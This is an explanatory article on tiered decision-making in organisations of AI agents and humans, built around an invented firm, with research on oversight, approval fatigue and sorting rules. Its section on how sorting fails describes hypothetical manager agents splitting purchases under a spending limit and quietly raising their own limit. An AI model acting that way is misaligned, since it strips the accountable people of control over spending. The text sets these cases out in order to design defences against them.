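# Tiered decision-making in organisations of AI agents and humans: managers, votes, constitutional councils and emergency override

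## What the four tiers are and where the idea comes from

Tiered decision-making divides authority into four tiers, each with its own decision-makers, powers and procedure, in an organisation where AI agents do much of the work alongside people. An AI agent is a software system that runs on an AI model and plans and takes actions, such as editing code, sending email or spending money. Manager agents run the daily work by splitting it into tasks, assigning the tasks to other agents or to people, and checking the results. The members of the organisation vote on large budgets and on rules. A small constitutional council judges whether decisions comply with the organisation's founding charter. Named humans hold an emergency override, which lets them stop, freeze or reverse activity without the normal procedure.

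### One firm, four decisions

Tarnbeck is an invented software firm with 200 AI agents, 12 human staff and a shared treasury of $4 million.

On Monday a customer reports that Tarnbeck's invoices carry the wrong date. A manager agent reads the report, assigns one coding agent to reproduce the fault and another to write a patch, runs the tests and releases the fix. The job takes eleven minutes and costs six dollars in computing. The fix is recorded in the weekly log, which staff may or may not read far enough to see.

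On Tuesday the same manager agent proposes a payroll product that would cost $300,000. Its spending limit is $5,000, so the proposal goes to the members. Passing a decision up to a tier with more authority is called escalation. Tarnbeck's members are its 12 staff, who hold a million voting tokens between them in unequal amounts. Each token counts as one vote, so a token vote is more like a shareholders' meeting than a public election. A member who is short of time can assign their votes to a delegate to cast for them.

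Voting stays open for five days, and the result is valid only if it reaches the quorum, the minimum participation or support a vote needs. Tarnbeck's quorum is 400,000 tokens cast, so with 350,000 for the payroll product and 20,000 against, the proposal would fail even though almost 95 per cent of the votes favoured it. If it passes, a timelock, a compulsory delay between approving a decision and carrying it out, holds the money back for two more days. During that time, anyone who spots a mistake or a theft in the approved text can object before the money moves.

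A harder case comes up later in the week, when one member wants to remove a clause in Tarnbeck's charter that forbids agents to sign contracts with customers. The charter contains the founding rules, which rank above ordinary decisions. The members vote on the change for five days, and then a council of three staff and two outsiders has two weeks to review the result. The council can refuse the amendment if the vote didn't follow the procedure or if the new text conflicts with clauses that the charter protects from change. It doesn't judge whether agents would sign good contracts.

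At three on Saturday morning a purchasing agent gets stuck in a loop and starts renting cloud servers at $900 a minute. That would empty the treasury in about three days, before a five-day vote could close. Tarnbeck lets a multisignature wallet freeze any agent's spending. The wallet is a blockchain account that acts only when a set number of key-holders have signed, in this case any two of three named staff. Two of them sign, and the spending stops after ten minutes and $9,000. The following week the members hold a ratification vote on whether to confirm the freeze or lift it.

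| Tier | Who sits in it at Tarnbeck | Decision | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager agents | AI agents with spending limits | Assign a bug fix | 11 minutes |
| Member vote | Token holders and their delegates | Fund a $300,000 product | 7 days |
| Constitutional council | Three staff, two outsiders | Review a charter change | Up to 19 days, with the vote |
| Emergency override | Any two of three named staff | Freeze a leaking agent | 10 minutes |

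The tiers have different powers rather than forming a simple ranking. Tarnbeck's three key-holders can halt anything an agent does, faster than any other group of humans in the firm, but they cannot fund a product or change the charter. The council can reject a charter amendment but cannot propose one.

### What the code enforces

Tarnbeck could run all of this on paper, with a bank account and a lawyer, but most of the organisations that have tried votes and emergency powers in this form put their rules into software, as smart contracts. A smart contract is a program that automatically carries out the terms of an agreement. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) gives the example of one agent hiring another for a computation. The hiring agent deposits the payment in the contract, and the other agent submits a cryptographic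 proof that it has finished. The contract then checks the proof and releases the money, so the agents have to trust the code but not each other.

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) applies the same idea to a whole organisation. Smart contracts hold its funds and rules, and its members change them by voting. If Tarnbeck were a DAO, the contract would release the $300,000 from the treasury once it had counted the votes and the timelock had run out. A treasurer would not have to approve the payment and could not block it.

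This works for anything a program can count, such as votes, signatures, sums and days, but it works badly for facts outside the blockchain. Xu asks who would attest that an agent had delivered a parcel or maintained a machine, and finds no good answer where the verifier may also be an automated system. A charter raises a similar difficulty, because "No payment above $5,000 without a vote" can be written as code but "Agents shall deal fairly with customers" cannot. This is one reason to have a council of people.

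### A charter is not a model's constitution

The word "constitution" has a second meaning in AI. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour the company intends for its AI model, Claude. Anthropic uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on what the model should be like. It governs the model's character wherever the model works, while a charter governs one organisation's decisions, whichever models its agents run on.

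Breaches of the two also have different remedies. If a Tarnbeck vote breaches the charter, the council can void the decision, which closes the matter. Anthropic accepts that a model may depart from its constitution. The fault then lies in the model's behaviour rather than in a decision that can be voided, so the remedy is more training or tighter limits on the model's use. Tarnbeck's 200 agents may well have a constitution that a supplier wrote without Tarnbeck's input.

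*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a body with a similar name to the constitutional councils but a different role. Its "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly chosen Americans would select three model constitutions, and AI companies would have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts. The council would set standards for models across a market rather than rule on whether a particular organisation had kept to its own charter.

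### Two lines of descent

The manager tier comes from software engineering. Programmers needed a way to divide a job among several AI agents, and they settled on a few patterns. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI's Swarm framework used handoffs. In customer service, for example, a triage agent works out what the customer needs and transfers control, with the relevant context, to a billing or technical agent. No agent stays in charge of the whole job. OpenAI has since replaced Swarm with its Agents SDK.

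Other systems keep one agent in charge. In *Mozi* (2026), a design for drug-discovery research, a supervisor agent writes a short plan, delegates the steps to specialised workers, checks each step once it is done, and replans if it failed. The program limits each worker to a fixed list of tools. An instruction in the prompt would be a weaker limit because a model can misread or ignore it.

These frameworks barely address authority because they hardly need to. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a design for governing agents that belong to different owners, points out that the best-known frameworks presume a single organisation that owns every agent, writes the rules and can inspect everything. Such an owner can overrule any agent at will. The paper also cites a survey of 52 multi-agent designs, 68 per cent of which made collective choices by dictatorship or simple plurality voting.

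Votes, delays and emergency councils come from blockchain organisations, whose members are mostly human, and the early history of these organisations explains much of the design. In 2016 investors put a record crowdfunding sum into a venture fund called The DAO. Within weeks an attacker exploited a fault in its code and drained about $50 million. The fund ran on a smart contract, which is hard to alter once it is running, so members could not simply patch it. Investors recovered the money only because most of the Ethereum network, the blockchain underneath, moved to an altered version of the ledger in which the theft had no effect. In 2022 an attacker emptied another organisation, Build Finance DAO, without exploiting a fault in the code, by buying enough tokens to control its votes.

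Timelocks give members time to react to an attack of the second sort. Some DAOs have guarded against the first sort by setting up a security council, an elected or appointed group with emergency powers. Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, has one. Neither measure fixes the usual weakness of token votes, which is low turnout. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents and blockchains, cites a study by Cong and colleagues in which average participation in DAO votes was 6.3 per cent and the top tenth of voters controlled 76.2 per cent of the voting power.

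### The Hierarchical Autonomous Agent Swarm

In 2023 David Shapiro started the Hierarchical Autonomous Agent Swarm (HAAS), an open-source GitHub project and an early attempt to give a whole population of AI agents a constitutional structure. Its repository is named OpenAI_Agent_Swarm, but it is not an OpenAI product and is unrelated to the Swarm framework. SourcePulse's *OpenAI_Agent_Swarm*, a summary of the project, describes three ranks. A Supreme Oversight Board of "archetypal" agents handles ethics and the highest decisions, executive agents turn the board's directives into plans for their own domains, and sub-agents do the tasks. An agent can create and terminate agents below it, under strict rules about which privileges they inherit. The whole swarm serves a fixed mission: "Reduce suffering, increase prosperity, increase understanding".

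Shapiro had already proposed a similar structure within a single agent. *Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities* (Shapiro, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes six layers, from an "Aspirational Layer" that holds the moral principles down to a "Task Prosecution" layer that acts. The top layer monitors the others and steps in when they deviate. HAAS uses the same arrangement, with agents in place of layers.

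Of the four tiers, HAAS had managers and something like a constitutional council. SourcePulse records no member vote, and no named humans had the power to stop the board; the stated aim was full autonomy. The lack of a human override is a serious gap because the board, executives and sub-agents all ran through one company's interface, so a flaw in the underlying model could affect the board and the agents it oversaw in the same way at the same time.

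The project also didn't get far enough to test the idea. Its GitHub repository drew about 3,000 stars (users' bookmarks), according to Ecosyste.ms' *OpenAI_Agent_Swarm*, but MeshKore's *OpenAI_Agent_Swarm* (2026) dates its last activity to 16 February 2024. HAAS is therefore evidence of little beyond what people wanted to build. Later designs tend to put humans where Shapiro put agents. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), for instance, a Human Committee of stakeholders, ethicists and lawyers writes a System Charter, and the humans can override the agents even when the agents all agree.

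The two lines of descent meet in Xu's "Agentic DAO", a DAO whose voting members are AI agents, with or without humans. In Xu's example, the agents that supply a shared computing network vote on prices, upgrades and the division of resources. Their votes are weighted by the computing power they contribute, the reputation they have earned or the tokens they hold. The term specifies who votes but not how the other tiers work. Tarnbeck is not an agentic DAO because only staff vote, but it would become one if its charter gave tokens to the manager agents. Xu wants agents to be economic peers of humans, free of human sponsors, but also asks for emergency pauses, several independent signatures on large transactions and human jurisdiction over critical infrastructure. These controls seem hard to reconcile with the agents' independence, and Xu does not fully resolve the conflict.

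### Speed, legitimacy and oversight

People argue for and against tiers in terms of three qualities, and each of them is vague until someone says how to observe it.

Speed is the time from when someone proposes a decision to when it takes effect, including any timelock. In an emergency, it is measured from when the harm starts. Xu notes that AI agents decide in milliseconds while blockchains take seconds to minutes to confirm a transaction. A small trial shows that this difference hardly matters for most governance. #B4mad Industries, which operates a fleet of AI agents, ran its DAO contracts on a test network, and *DAO Deployment* records a complete cycle of proposal, vote, timelock and payment in about two minutes. One account held all the tokens, so the vote required no persuasion. Almost all of Tarnbeck's seven days is time its members have set aside for people to read, argue and object.

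Legitimacy here means that those bound by a decision accept it, whether or not it was wise or just. Observers can judge this by whether the losing side complies, how many members file challenges and how many leave. Ethereum's rescue of The DAO is an unusually clear case, because the people who rejected it kept the old ledger running, and that ledger still runs today as Ethereum Classic. Acceptance is harder to judge with AI agents, because an agent may follow a new rule only because its instructions or the code leave it no alternative, in which case its compliance is not evidence of acceptance. It is better to look at whether the humans accept the decision, including each agent's principal, the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that answers for it.

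Oversight is the ability of accountable humans to see a decision and to change it, and an organisation can have one ability without the other. Suppose each of Tarnbeck's agents makes 50 decisions a day. Reading all 10,000 at two minutes each would take 333 hours, and twelve people working eight-hour days have 96. Even with a perfect log and no other work, the staff would leave more than two-thirds of the decisions unread. Oversight should therefore be measured by the share of important decisions that reach a named person in time, and by how long that person needs to reverse one.

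In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) accept that agents act faster than any human review cycle, but warn against adding automated controllers until people are no longer involved. They want humans to lead the auditing, and a record of the objectives that humans give each agent, so that responsibility stays traceable. On the definition used here, they are right to separate automated checking from human oversight. A manager agent that checks other agents may well catch errors, but it adds to oversight only if an accountable human can see what it found and act on it.

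### How many organisations run all four tiers

As of late 2026, apparently no organisation made up of AI agents has all four tiers in operation. AI Frontiers' *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* says that autonomous organisations capable of sophisticated, multistage operations "aren't here yet". Some platforms have single tiers. On the UOMI Network, agents cast votes on behalf of token holders under rules fixed in advance, according to *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026), while on another platform, Virtuals, users govern the agents. Olas, which has more than 4,000 deployed agents by the count in *Toward Web 4.0*, has them carry out blockchain transactions through multisignature wallets. AgentCity's design includes all four functions, but its designers have deferred the full results of their experiment.

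#B4mad comes closest among the live cases, with a working fleet of agents and a DAO to fund it. Research-Rachmaninov (2026), in *DAO-Funded AI Agents*, recommends recurring budgets for its routine costs and a separate proposal for each exceptional expense, much the same split as between Tarnbeck's bug fix and its payroll product. The same analysis advises tight limits on any voting rights for the agents, for fear that they would capture the DAO. That gives #B4mad two of the tiers, and the one published vote had a single voter.

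Evidence about the tiers therefore comes from different sources. Most of what is known about how votes, timelocks and emergency councils perform with real money and under real attacks comes from human-run DAOs, while manager agents and agent voters have mostly been tested in experiments. The DAO findings do not apply unchanged to agents, because a turnout of 6.3 per cent reflects people with other things to do, while an agent can vote on every proposal, at any hour, using only some computing power.

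## How decisions are sorted between the tiers

A sorting rule assigns each proposed decision to a tier. Tarnbeck's $5,000 limit is the simplest kind because it depends only on cost, and sorting by cost alone would misplace two of the firm's four decisions. Removing a charter clause costs nothing, and the purchasing agent that got stuck in a loop rented its servers one at a time, each for far less than $5,000. A better rule also depends on how far the firm can undo the decision, how much harm each hour of waiting does, and whom the decision affects. Expensive, permanent and far-reaching decisions belong with a tier where many people have to agree, and urgent ones belong with a tier where few do, but some decisions fit both descriptions.

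### The price of consent

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained why one voting rule cannot suit every decision. They consider a group member who must choose a voting rule before knowing which decisions it will apply to. The member faces two costs, and both depend on how many people must agree before the group acts.

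The external cost is what the member expects to lose through decisions that others take against the member's interests. It falls as more people must agree, and reaches zero at unanimity, because the member can then veto anything harmful. The decision cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement, and Buchanan and Tullock also include the bargains that never get made. This cost rises slowly at first, because a group that needs only a few supporters can turn away from anyone who asks too much. It rises steeply near unanimity, because the group needs every holdout and each one gains by being stubborn. The sum of the two costs is usually U-shaped, and the best rule for the member is at its lowest point.

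Suppose Tarnbeck's 12 staff had one vote each and a decision required k of them to agree. A member expects to lose $150 for each person whose consent the rule does not require, so the external cost is 150(12 − k) dollars. Bargaining costs the member 10k(k − 1) dollars, which grows with the number of pairs who must reach agreement.

| Members who must agree (k) | External cost | Decision cost | Total |
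|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,650 | $0 | $1,650 |
| 4 | $1,200 | $120 | $1,320 |
| 7 | $750 | $420 | $1,170 |
| 8 | $600 | $560 | $1,160 |
| 9 | $450 | $720 | $1,170 |
| 12 | $0 | $1,320 | $1,320 |

The best rule here is eight out of twelve, though seven or nine would cost the member only $10 more. The best rule depends heavily on the stakes. If the loss per person is $10 instead of $150, the total is lowest at k = 1, and if the loss is $230, it is lowest at k = 12. With a more realistic surge in bargaining costs near unanimity, the best rule for the $230 loss would require fewer than twelve. The same people should therefore want different rules for different decisions, which is what Buchanan and Tullock mean by having a constitution. They give a bare majority no special status among these rules.

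The rule k = 1 needs care because it lets *any* member commit the whole group. Their example is a town where any resident can order street repairs at the expense of all taxpayers. Each resident weighs the full benefit against a small share of the cost, so the town repairs too much. Two hundred agents ordering computing power from a shared treasury are in much the same position. It would be better for the town to name one road commissioner, and for Tarnbeck to name one manager agent with a limit. Charging users for what they order also reduces the external cost, so fewer people need to agree.

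The argument depends on the member not knowing who will win later votes. It fails where a lasting coalition can expect to win most of them, and Tarnbeck's unequal token holdings could produce such a coalition.

### Adding delay and reversibility

Buchanan and Tullock's curves have no clock, and they do not separate mistakes that a group can undo from mistakes that it can't. The following extension is only an illustration with invented numbers. For each tier, add up three amounts:

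cost = staff time + (days of waiting × cost per day) + (chance of a wrong decision × loss the firm cannot undo)

Suppose a manager agent costs $6 per decision, acts at once and is wrong 10 per cent of the time. A member vote costs $3,000 in staff time, takes seven days and is wrong 3 per cent of the time. A vote followed by council review costs $8,000, takes 19 days and is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Using the emergency key-holders costs $200 in their time and takes ten minutes, but they can only halt things.

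| Decision | Loss the firm cannot undo | Cost of waiting | Manager agent | Member vote | Vote and council | Key-holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | $50 | $200 a day | **$11** | $4,400 | $11,800 | no power |
| Payroll product | $240,000 | $500 a day | $24,000 | **$13,700** | $19,900 | no power |
| Charter clause | $2 million | $100 a day | $200,000 | $63,700 | **$29,900** | no power |
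| Looping agent | little, if they lift a mistaken freeze | $900 a minute | did not notice | whole treasury | whole treasury | **$9,200** |

By this calculation, each decision belongs in the tier where Tarnbeck put it, but the payroll product is a close call. If the firm paid for it in instalments and could recover 80 per cent of the money instead of 20, the manager agent would become the cheapest tier, at about $6,000 compared with $8,300 for a vote. The manager agent would also become the cheapest if its error rate fell below about 5.7 per cent. So as agents improve, more decisions would move down to them. The calculation doesn't include whether the members would accept a $300,000 commitment that none of them had made.

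### Sorting rules in use

Cardano, a human-run blockchain network, sorts decisions by type. According to *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a treasury withdrawal needs 67 per cent of the votes of delegated representatives and more than 67 per cent of a constitutional committee. A hard fork, an upgrade that the network's nodes must install, needs 60 per cent of the representatives, the same committee majority, and 51 per cent of the operators who run the nodes. The operators do not vote on withdrawals, which do not affect their machines, and the committee does not vote on motions of no confidence. Arbitrum likewise separates constitutional from non-constitutional proposals, and Ruan and Zhang leave AgentCity's constitutional parameters to human principals and its operational ones to agents.

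Types work when decisions come a few at a time and someone can label each one. Manager agents produce them by the thousand, so designers use scores. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, describe a system of AI agents on a commercial platform that businesses with many branches use for schedules, training and similar work. It gives each task a risk score from four signals, each between 0 and 1:

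risk = 0.35 × severity of the operation + 0.25 × number of objects affected + 0.25 × whether it crosses brands or locations + 0.15 × recent failure rate of similar tasks

Reading data has a severity of 0, a single change 0.3 and a batch of changes 0.7. Read-only tasks that score 0.25 or less get the lightest treatment. A second AI agent reviews riskier tasks before they run, and the riskiest are also checked afterwards. A batch change across two brands, with 0.5 for objects affected and a failure rate of 0.1, would score 0.635, above the 0.60 threshold for the top tier. These are tiers of review, mostly by AI, with human confirmation for risky actions. Unlike Tarnbeck's tiers, they do not have separate decision-makers.

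On 537 real tasks over four weeks, the system put 54.7 per cent in the light tier, 30.4 per cent in the middle and 14.9 per cent at the top. It moved 8.2 per cent to a higher tier while they were running. Compared with full review of every task, sorting cut the average time from 42.1 to 22.4 seconds and the cost from 9.8 to 4.1 cents a task. High-risk errors that escaped review stayed about as rare, at 0.5 against 0.6 per cent. The rate for a single agent without any of these controls was 12.8 per cent. Pan and Hou tested their own product on only one platform, but few designs for tiered agents have been tested on real tasks at all.

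In a weighted sum, low scores on other signals can mask one alarming score. The most severe operation possible, on a single object with no other warning sign, scores only about 0.35 on Pan and Hou's scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating whole agent systems, avoids this by putting a system in the top tier if any one score is high. A group of agents takes the highest tier of any agent in it. These rules put more systems in the top tier, which means more work when the reviewers are people.

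### Exceptions and the people who handle them

Firms had this staffing problem long before AI agents. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) models a firm in which it is costly to match each problem with someone who can solve it. The cheapest arrangement is a hierarchy. Production workers learn to solve the common, easy problems and pass the rest up to specialists who can solve the rarer, harder ones. Nobody has to know everything, and specialists don't spend time on routine work. However, the size of the firm depends on the specialists' time. If workers pass up a fifth of their problems, and a specialist spends a quarter as long on each as a worker does, one specialist can support twenty workers.

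Tarnbeck's 200 agents make 10,000 decisions a day. If 1 per cent go to a human and each takes ten minutes to review, the reviews take 16.7 hours a day, which requires about two full-time reviewers. At 5 per cent, they take 83 hours and require about ten reviewers, in a firm with 12 staff. If people had to review 14.9 per cent, the share that reached the top tier on Pan and Hou's platform, Tarnbeck would need 31 reviewers.

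Most of that queue may be false alarms. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 decisions need a human, and a classifier catches 45 of them but also flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones. The reviewers then get 244 cases a day, of which 199 are harmless, and the work takes five people. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends converting error rates into queue length in this way before an agent goes live. It also recommends naming the person who owns each escalated decision and ensuring they have the power to stop it.

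Garicano's hierarchy fits AI agents imperfectly. It relies on workers recognising what they do not know, but an AI agent may be confident and wrong. It also sends hard cases to specialists because they know more, whereas Tarnbeck's payroll decision goes to the members because the money is theirs, even though the manager agent may well know more about payroll software.

### What reviewers do with the queue

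Three common labels describe how much people are involved in an agent's decisions. Mondaq reports how Sagar Shah of the consultancy McKinsey defined them at a London conference in September 2026. With a human *in command*, the agent may prepare the work but takes no binding action until a person signs it off. A human *in the loop* shares the decision and can redirect the agent while it works. A human *on the loop* supervises a repeatable task and steps in when something looks wrong. Tarnbeck's members are in command of the payroll product. Its staff are on the loop for bug fixes if someone reads the log.

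All three arrangements assume that the person is paying attention. The largest test of this assumption is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of the coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic had a research vendor replace one prompt with a plainly dangerous command while 1,053 paid testers were working. The testers stopped it 13.6 per cent of the time, and an automated classifier stopped 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier its default, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk, but neither fact easily explains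 the decline within sessions.

Two other studies of coding and file-handling agents support the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of damage by agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as trust, because users may simply be approving out of habit, fatigue or a wish to get on with the job. It suggests stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse.

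People could instead do the sorting themselves, in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second had a model review them, and a third wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. A charter that refers every hard case to a human would likewise only postpone the sorting.

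According to Anthropic's figures, users reject only 3 per cent of individual permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to judge as a whole. An organisation might therefore make better use of its two reviewers by sending them ten plans rather than a hundred separate steps.

### A game of asking and checking

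If people tire of being asked, an agent that asked only when it mattered would be valuable. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models how an agent and a human could learn this together. At each step, the agent has an action ready and chooses to *play* (go ahead) or *ask*. At the same time, the human chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action or shut the agent down. In the other three combinations the action goes ahead, so the human cannot stop an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati exclude a forced override to isolate what would make an agent defer voluntarily.

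Their main result needs two assumptions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, meaning that when either player alone changes its behaviour, its payoff changes by the same amount as a shared quantity called the potential. The second, the ask-burden assumption, is that the part of the human's payoff outside the potential does not shrink when the agent asks less. It follows that if the agent gains by playing instead of asking in some situation, the human does not lose. The agent's gain equals the rise in the potential, and the human gains at least as much.

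The simplest way to meet both assumptions is to give the two players the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The main result then holds almost by definition, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. But they also prove that, if a completely safe pair of strategies exists, the safe pair with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither player can save effort by changing strategy alone without giving up safety. If the players' values differ by up to δ, the guarantee is weaker, and the human is sure to gain from the agent's playing only if the agent prefers playing by more than 2δ.

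In a grid world with lava on the agent's usual route, the players learned to avoid every violation while asking and overseeing on 28.2 per cent of steps, down from about half. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 0.1, compared with 50 for a violation, so a check was worth making if the chance of a violation exceeded 0.4 per cent. The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant handles tools such as email, payments or smart locks. In the held-out scenarios, the agent asked at 99.4 per cent of risky points and 3.9 per cent of safe ones.

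The "human" in that experiment was a second language model, trained alongside the first. The result shows that two models can learn to coordinate, but not how a person who has already seen fifty prompts would respond. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) extends the model to players who each know something the other doesn't. In its simplest case, asking is worthwhile only if b × (loss avoided − cost of checking) exceeds the cost of asking, where b is the chance that the human has a reason to step in. If b is one in twenty, asking costs $5 of attention and checking costs $10, the agent should ask only if stepping in would avert a loss of more than $110.

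### How sorting fails

A manager agent at Tarnbeck could buy the payroll product without a vote by ordering sixty pieces of work at $5,000 each, because no single order would exceed its limit. An agent can split purchases this way without bad intent, as the looping purchasing agent did with servers.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied how steps that are each within the rules can together break them. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor, a request that looks harmless. In an experiment with 80 volunteers, people who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55 per cent of unsafe requests. This fell to 32.5 per cent with a full log that included the user's original instruction, and to 24.2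 per cent with a display that also spelled out the combined effect of the steps, although the difference between the last two figures may be due to chance. However, the median decision took 33 seconds with the fullest display, compared with 16 with the ordinary prompt, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

The usual remedy for splitting is a cumulative limit. If Tarnbeck capped each agent at $20,000 a week, the cap would block the sixty-part purchase after four orders and stop the server loop after 22 minutes, even if all three key-holders were asleep. But Tarnbeck has 200 agents, and sixty of them could place one order each. The cap therefore has to apply to each project or supplier, which means someone must decide which orders belong together, and legitimate orders will sometimes reach the cap in a busy week. Software can help link related steps. Hossain and colleagues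 built a monitor that traces which data went into which file, and it detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations in a test without human reviewers.

Mislabelling is harder to catch with numbers. Suppose a manager agent files a routine configuration update that raises its own spending limit from $5,000 to $50,000. The update costs nothing and anyone could reverse it in a second, so on cost and reversibility it resembles the bug fix. But it means the members no longer decide on purchases between $5,000 and $50,000. Tarnbeck can guard against this with a list of decisions that go to a vote whatever they cost, starting with changes to limits, voting rights and the sorting rule.

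A list covers only what its writers foresaw, and something has to classify the rest. Yan also built a classifier, using a Claude model, that reads a tool's description and labels its likely consequences. On 100 unfamiliar tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones, it matched the human label for the main action 90 per cent of the time and the full set of action labels 69 per cent of the time. It passes doubtful cases to a person, but when it is confident and wrong, the action falls under the wrong rule. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) points out that a coarse classifier blocks safe actions, while a very fine one takes a lot of work to maintain.

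The most serious failure is to let the lower tier decide what counts as an exception, because a manager agent is then subject to its limits only when it reports that it has reached them. The asking game and Garicano's hierarchy both let the lower tier decide by design. Pan and Hou guard against this by giving the sorting to a separate agent. The working agent can trigger a move to a higher tier but cannot lower its own. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) is stricter still. A separate component assigns one of four tiers, from automatic approval to a full hold, and can raise the organisation's default tier but never lower it.

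Rules that only move decisions up will move some up needlessly. On Pan and Hou's platform, about 3 per cent of middle-tier tasks were simple queries that belonged lower down, and each was delayed by about four seconds. With human reviewers taking ten minutes a case, the same rate would waste 15 hours a day at Tarnbeck. The separate sorter also places some decisions too low. Pan and Hou's platform at first put about 3.4 per cent of tasks in the wrong tier, which would be 340 decisions a day at Tarnbeck's volume. A sorter that runs on the same model as the workers may also miss the same problems they do.

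Random audits can find some of these errors. Examining 1 per cent of routine decisions for ten minutes each would take two more staff. They would have a 45 per cent chance of picking at least one of the sixty payroll orders, but only a 1 per cent chance of picking the single update that raised the spending limit. Uniform sampling is therefore useful for estimating how often decisions are sorted wrongly, but is likely to miss a rare, damaging mistake. Tarnbeck would do better to read every change to a limit or permission, as long as such changes are few, and to sample the other decisions.

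## Manager agents and the daily allocation of tasks and money

Suppose Tarnbeck's members approve the payroll product and the timelock runs out. A manager agent now has a goal and $300,000, but it still has to decide what to build first, which agents should build it and how much each may spend. It makes hundreds of these choices, each too small to justify another vote, and together they determine what the members get for their money.

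### One cycle of work

The manager begins by splitting the goal into tasks and recording which tasks have to wait for others. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes the usual form of such a plan, a directed acyclic graph. Each point in the graph is a task, each arrow leads to a task that depends on the one before it, and no path of arrows loops back to its start. A central plan of this kind suits human oversight because people can inspect and correct it before the work begins. A first prototype of the payroll product might need five tasks:

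| Task | Waits for | Days |
|---|---|---|
| A. Collect the tax rules | nothing | 2 |
| B. Design the database | nothing | 1 |
| C. Write the calculations | A and B | 4 |
| D. Build the screens | B | 3 |
| E. Test against old payslips | C and D | 2 |

The tasks add up to 12 days of work, but the longest chain (A, C, E) takes eight days, and adding agents can shorten it only if the tasks are split differently. If two agents each write half of the calculations in two days, the prototype is ready in six days.

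Next the manager assigns the tasks. *SearchSwarm* (2026), a study of agents that delegate research, lists what a delegator has to judge: when to delegate, how to define each subtask, what background the worker needs, and how to combine the results. Background is easy to neglect. If the manager doesn't mention that most of Tarnbeck's customers pay their staff weekly, the coding agent may write a calculator that works correctly but only for monthly pay.

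The manager also gives each task a budget and permissions. The agent that writes the calculations might receive $2,000 and write access to one folder, with no access to real payslips. When it finishes, the manager runs the tests and inspects the files, then accepts the work, sends it back or changes the plan. If an attempt succeeds 70 per cent of the time, three independent attempts all fail only 2.7 per cent of the time. But if the manager's instructions are wrong, every attempt will probably fail in the same way, so the manager should change something before it retries. After a few failures it should escalate the task, which adds to the reviewers' queue.

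In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) set out this cycle as a research problem. Their manager can inspect, add, remove, split and assign tasks, change their dependencies, and message workers. They model the work as a partially observable stochastic game, in which several decision-makers with their own goals act on incomplete information and chance affects the outcome. The manager sees the task graph and the messages, but it may not see a worker's detailed logs or know how the client ranks cost against quality. The client can change that ranking partway through the work.

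### Assigning work or inviting bids

With direct assignment, the manager picks a worker from a list and sends it the task. This is quick, but the manager has to know which workers are free and what each is good at, and the manager becomes a bottleneck when there are many workers.

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, proposed a different method for networks of computers that solve a problem together. A node with a task, the manager, announces it. Nodes that could do the task send bids, the manager awards the contract, and the winner does the work and reports back. The method addresses what Smith called the connection problem, which is matching waiting tasks with suitable idle nodes. The choice is mutual, since workers decide what to bid for and the manager decides whose bid to accept.

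Suppose Tarnbeck's manager wants 500 old payslips turned into test cases. A day's delay costs the firm $200, and a failed attempt costs $1,000 to put right. The manager gives each bid a score and awards the task to the lowest:

score = price + $200 × days + $1,000 × chance of failure

| Bidder | Price | Days | Past failure rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | $400 | 2 | 20% | $1,000 |
| Birch | $700 | 1 | 5% | **$950** |
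| Cedar | $250 | 4 | 40% | $1,450 |

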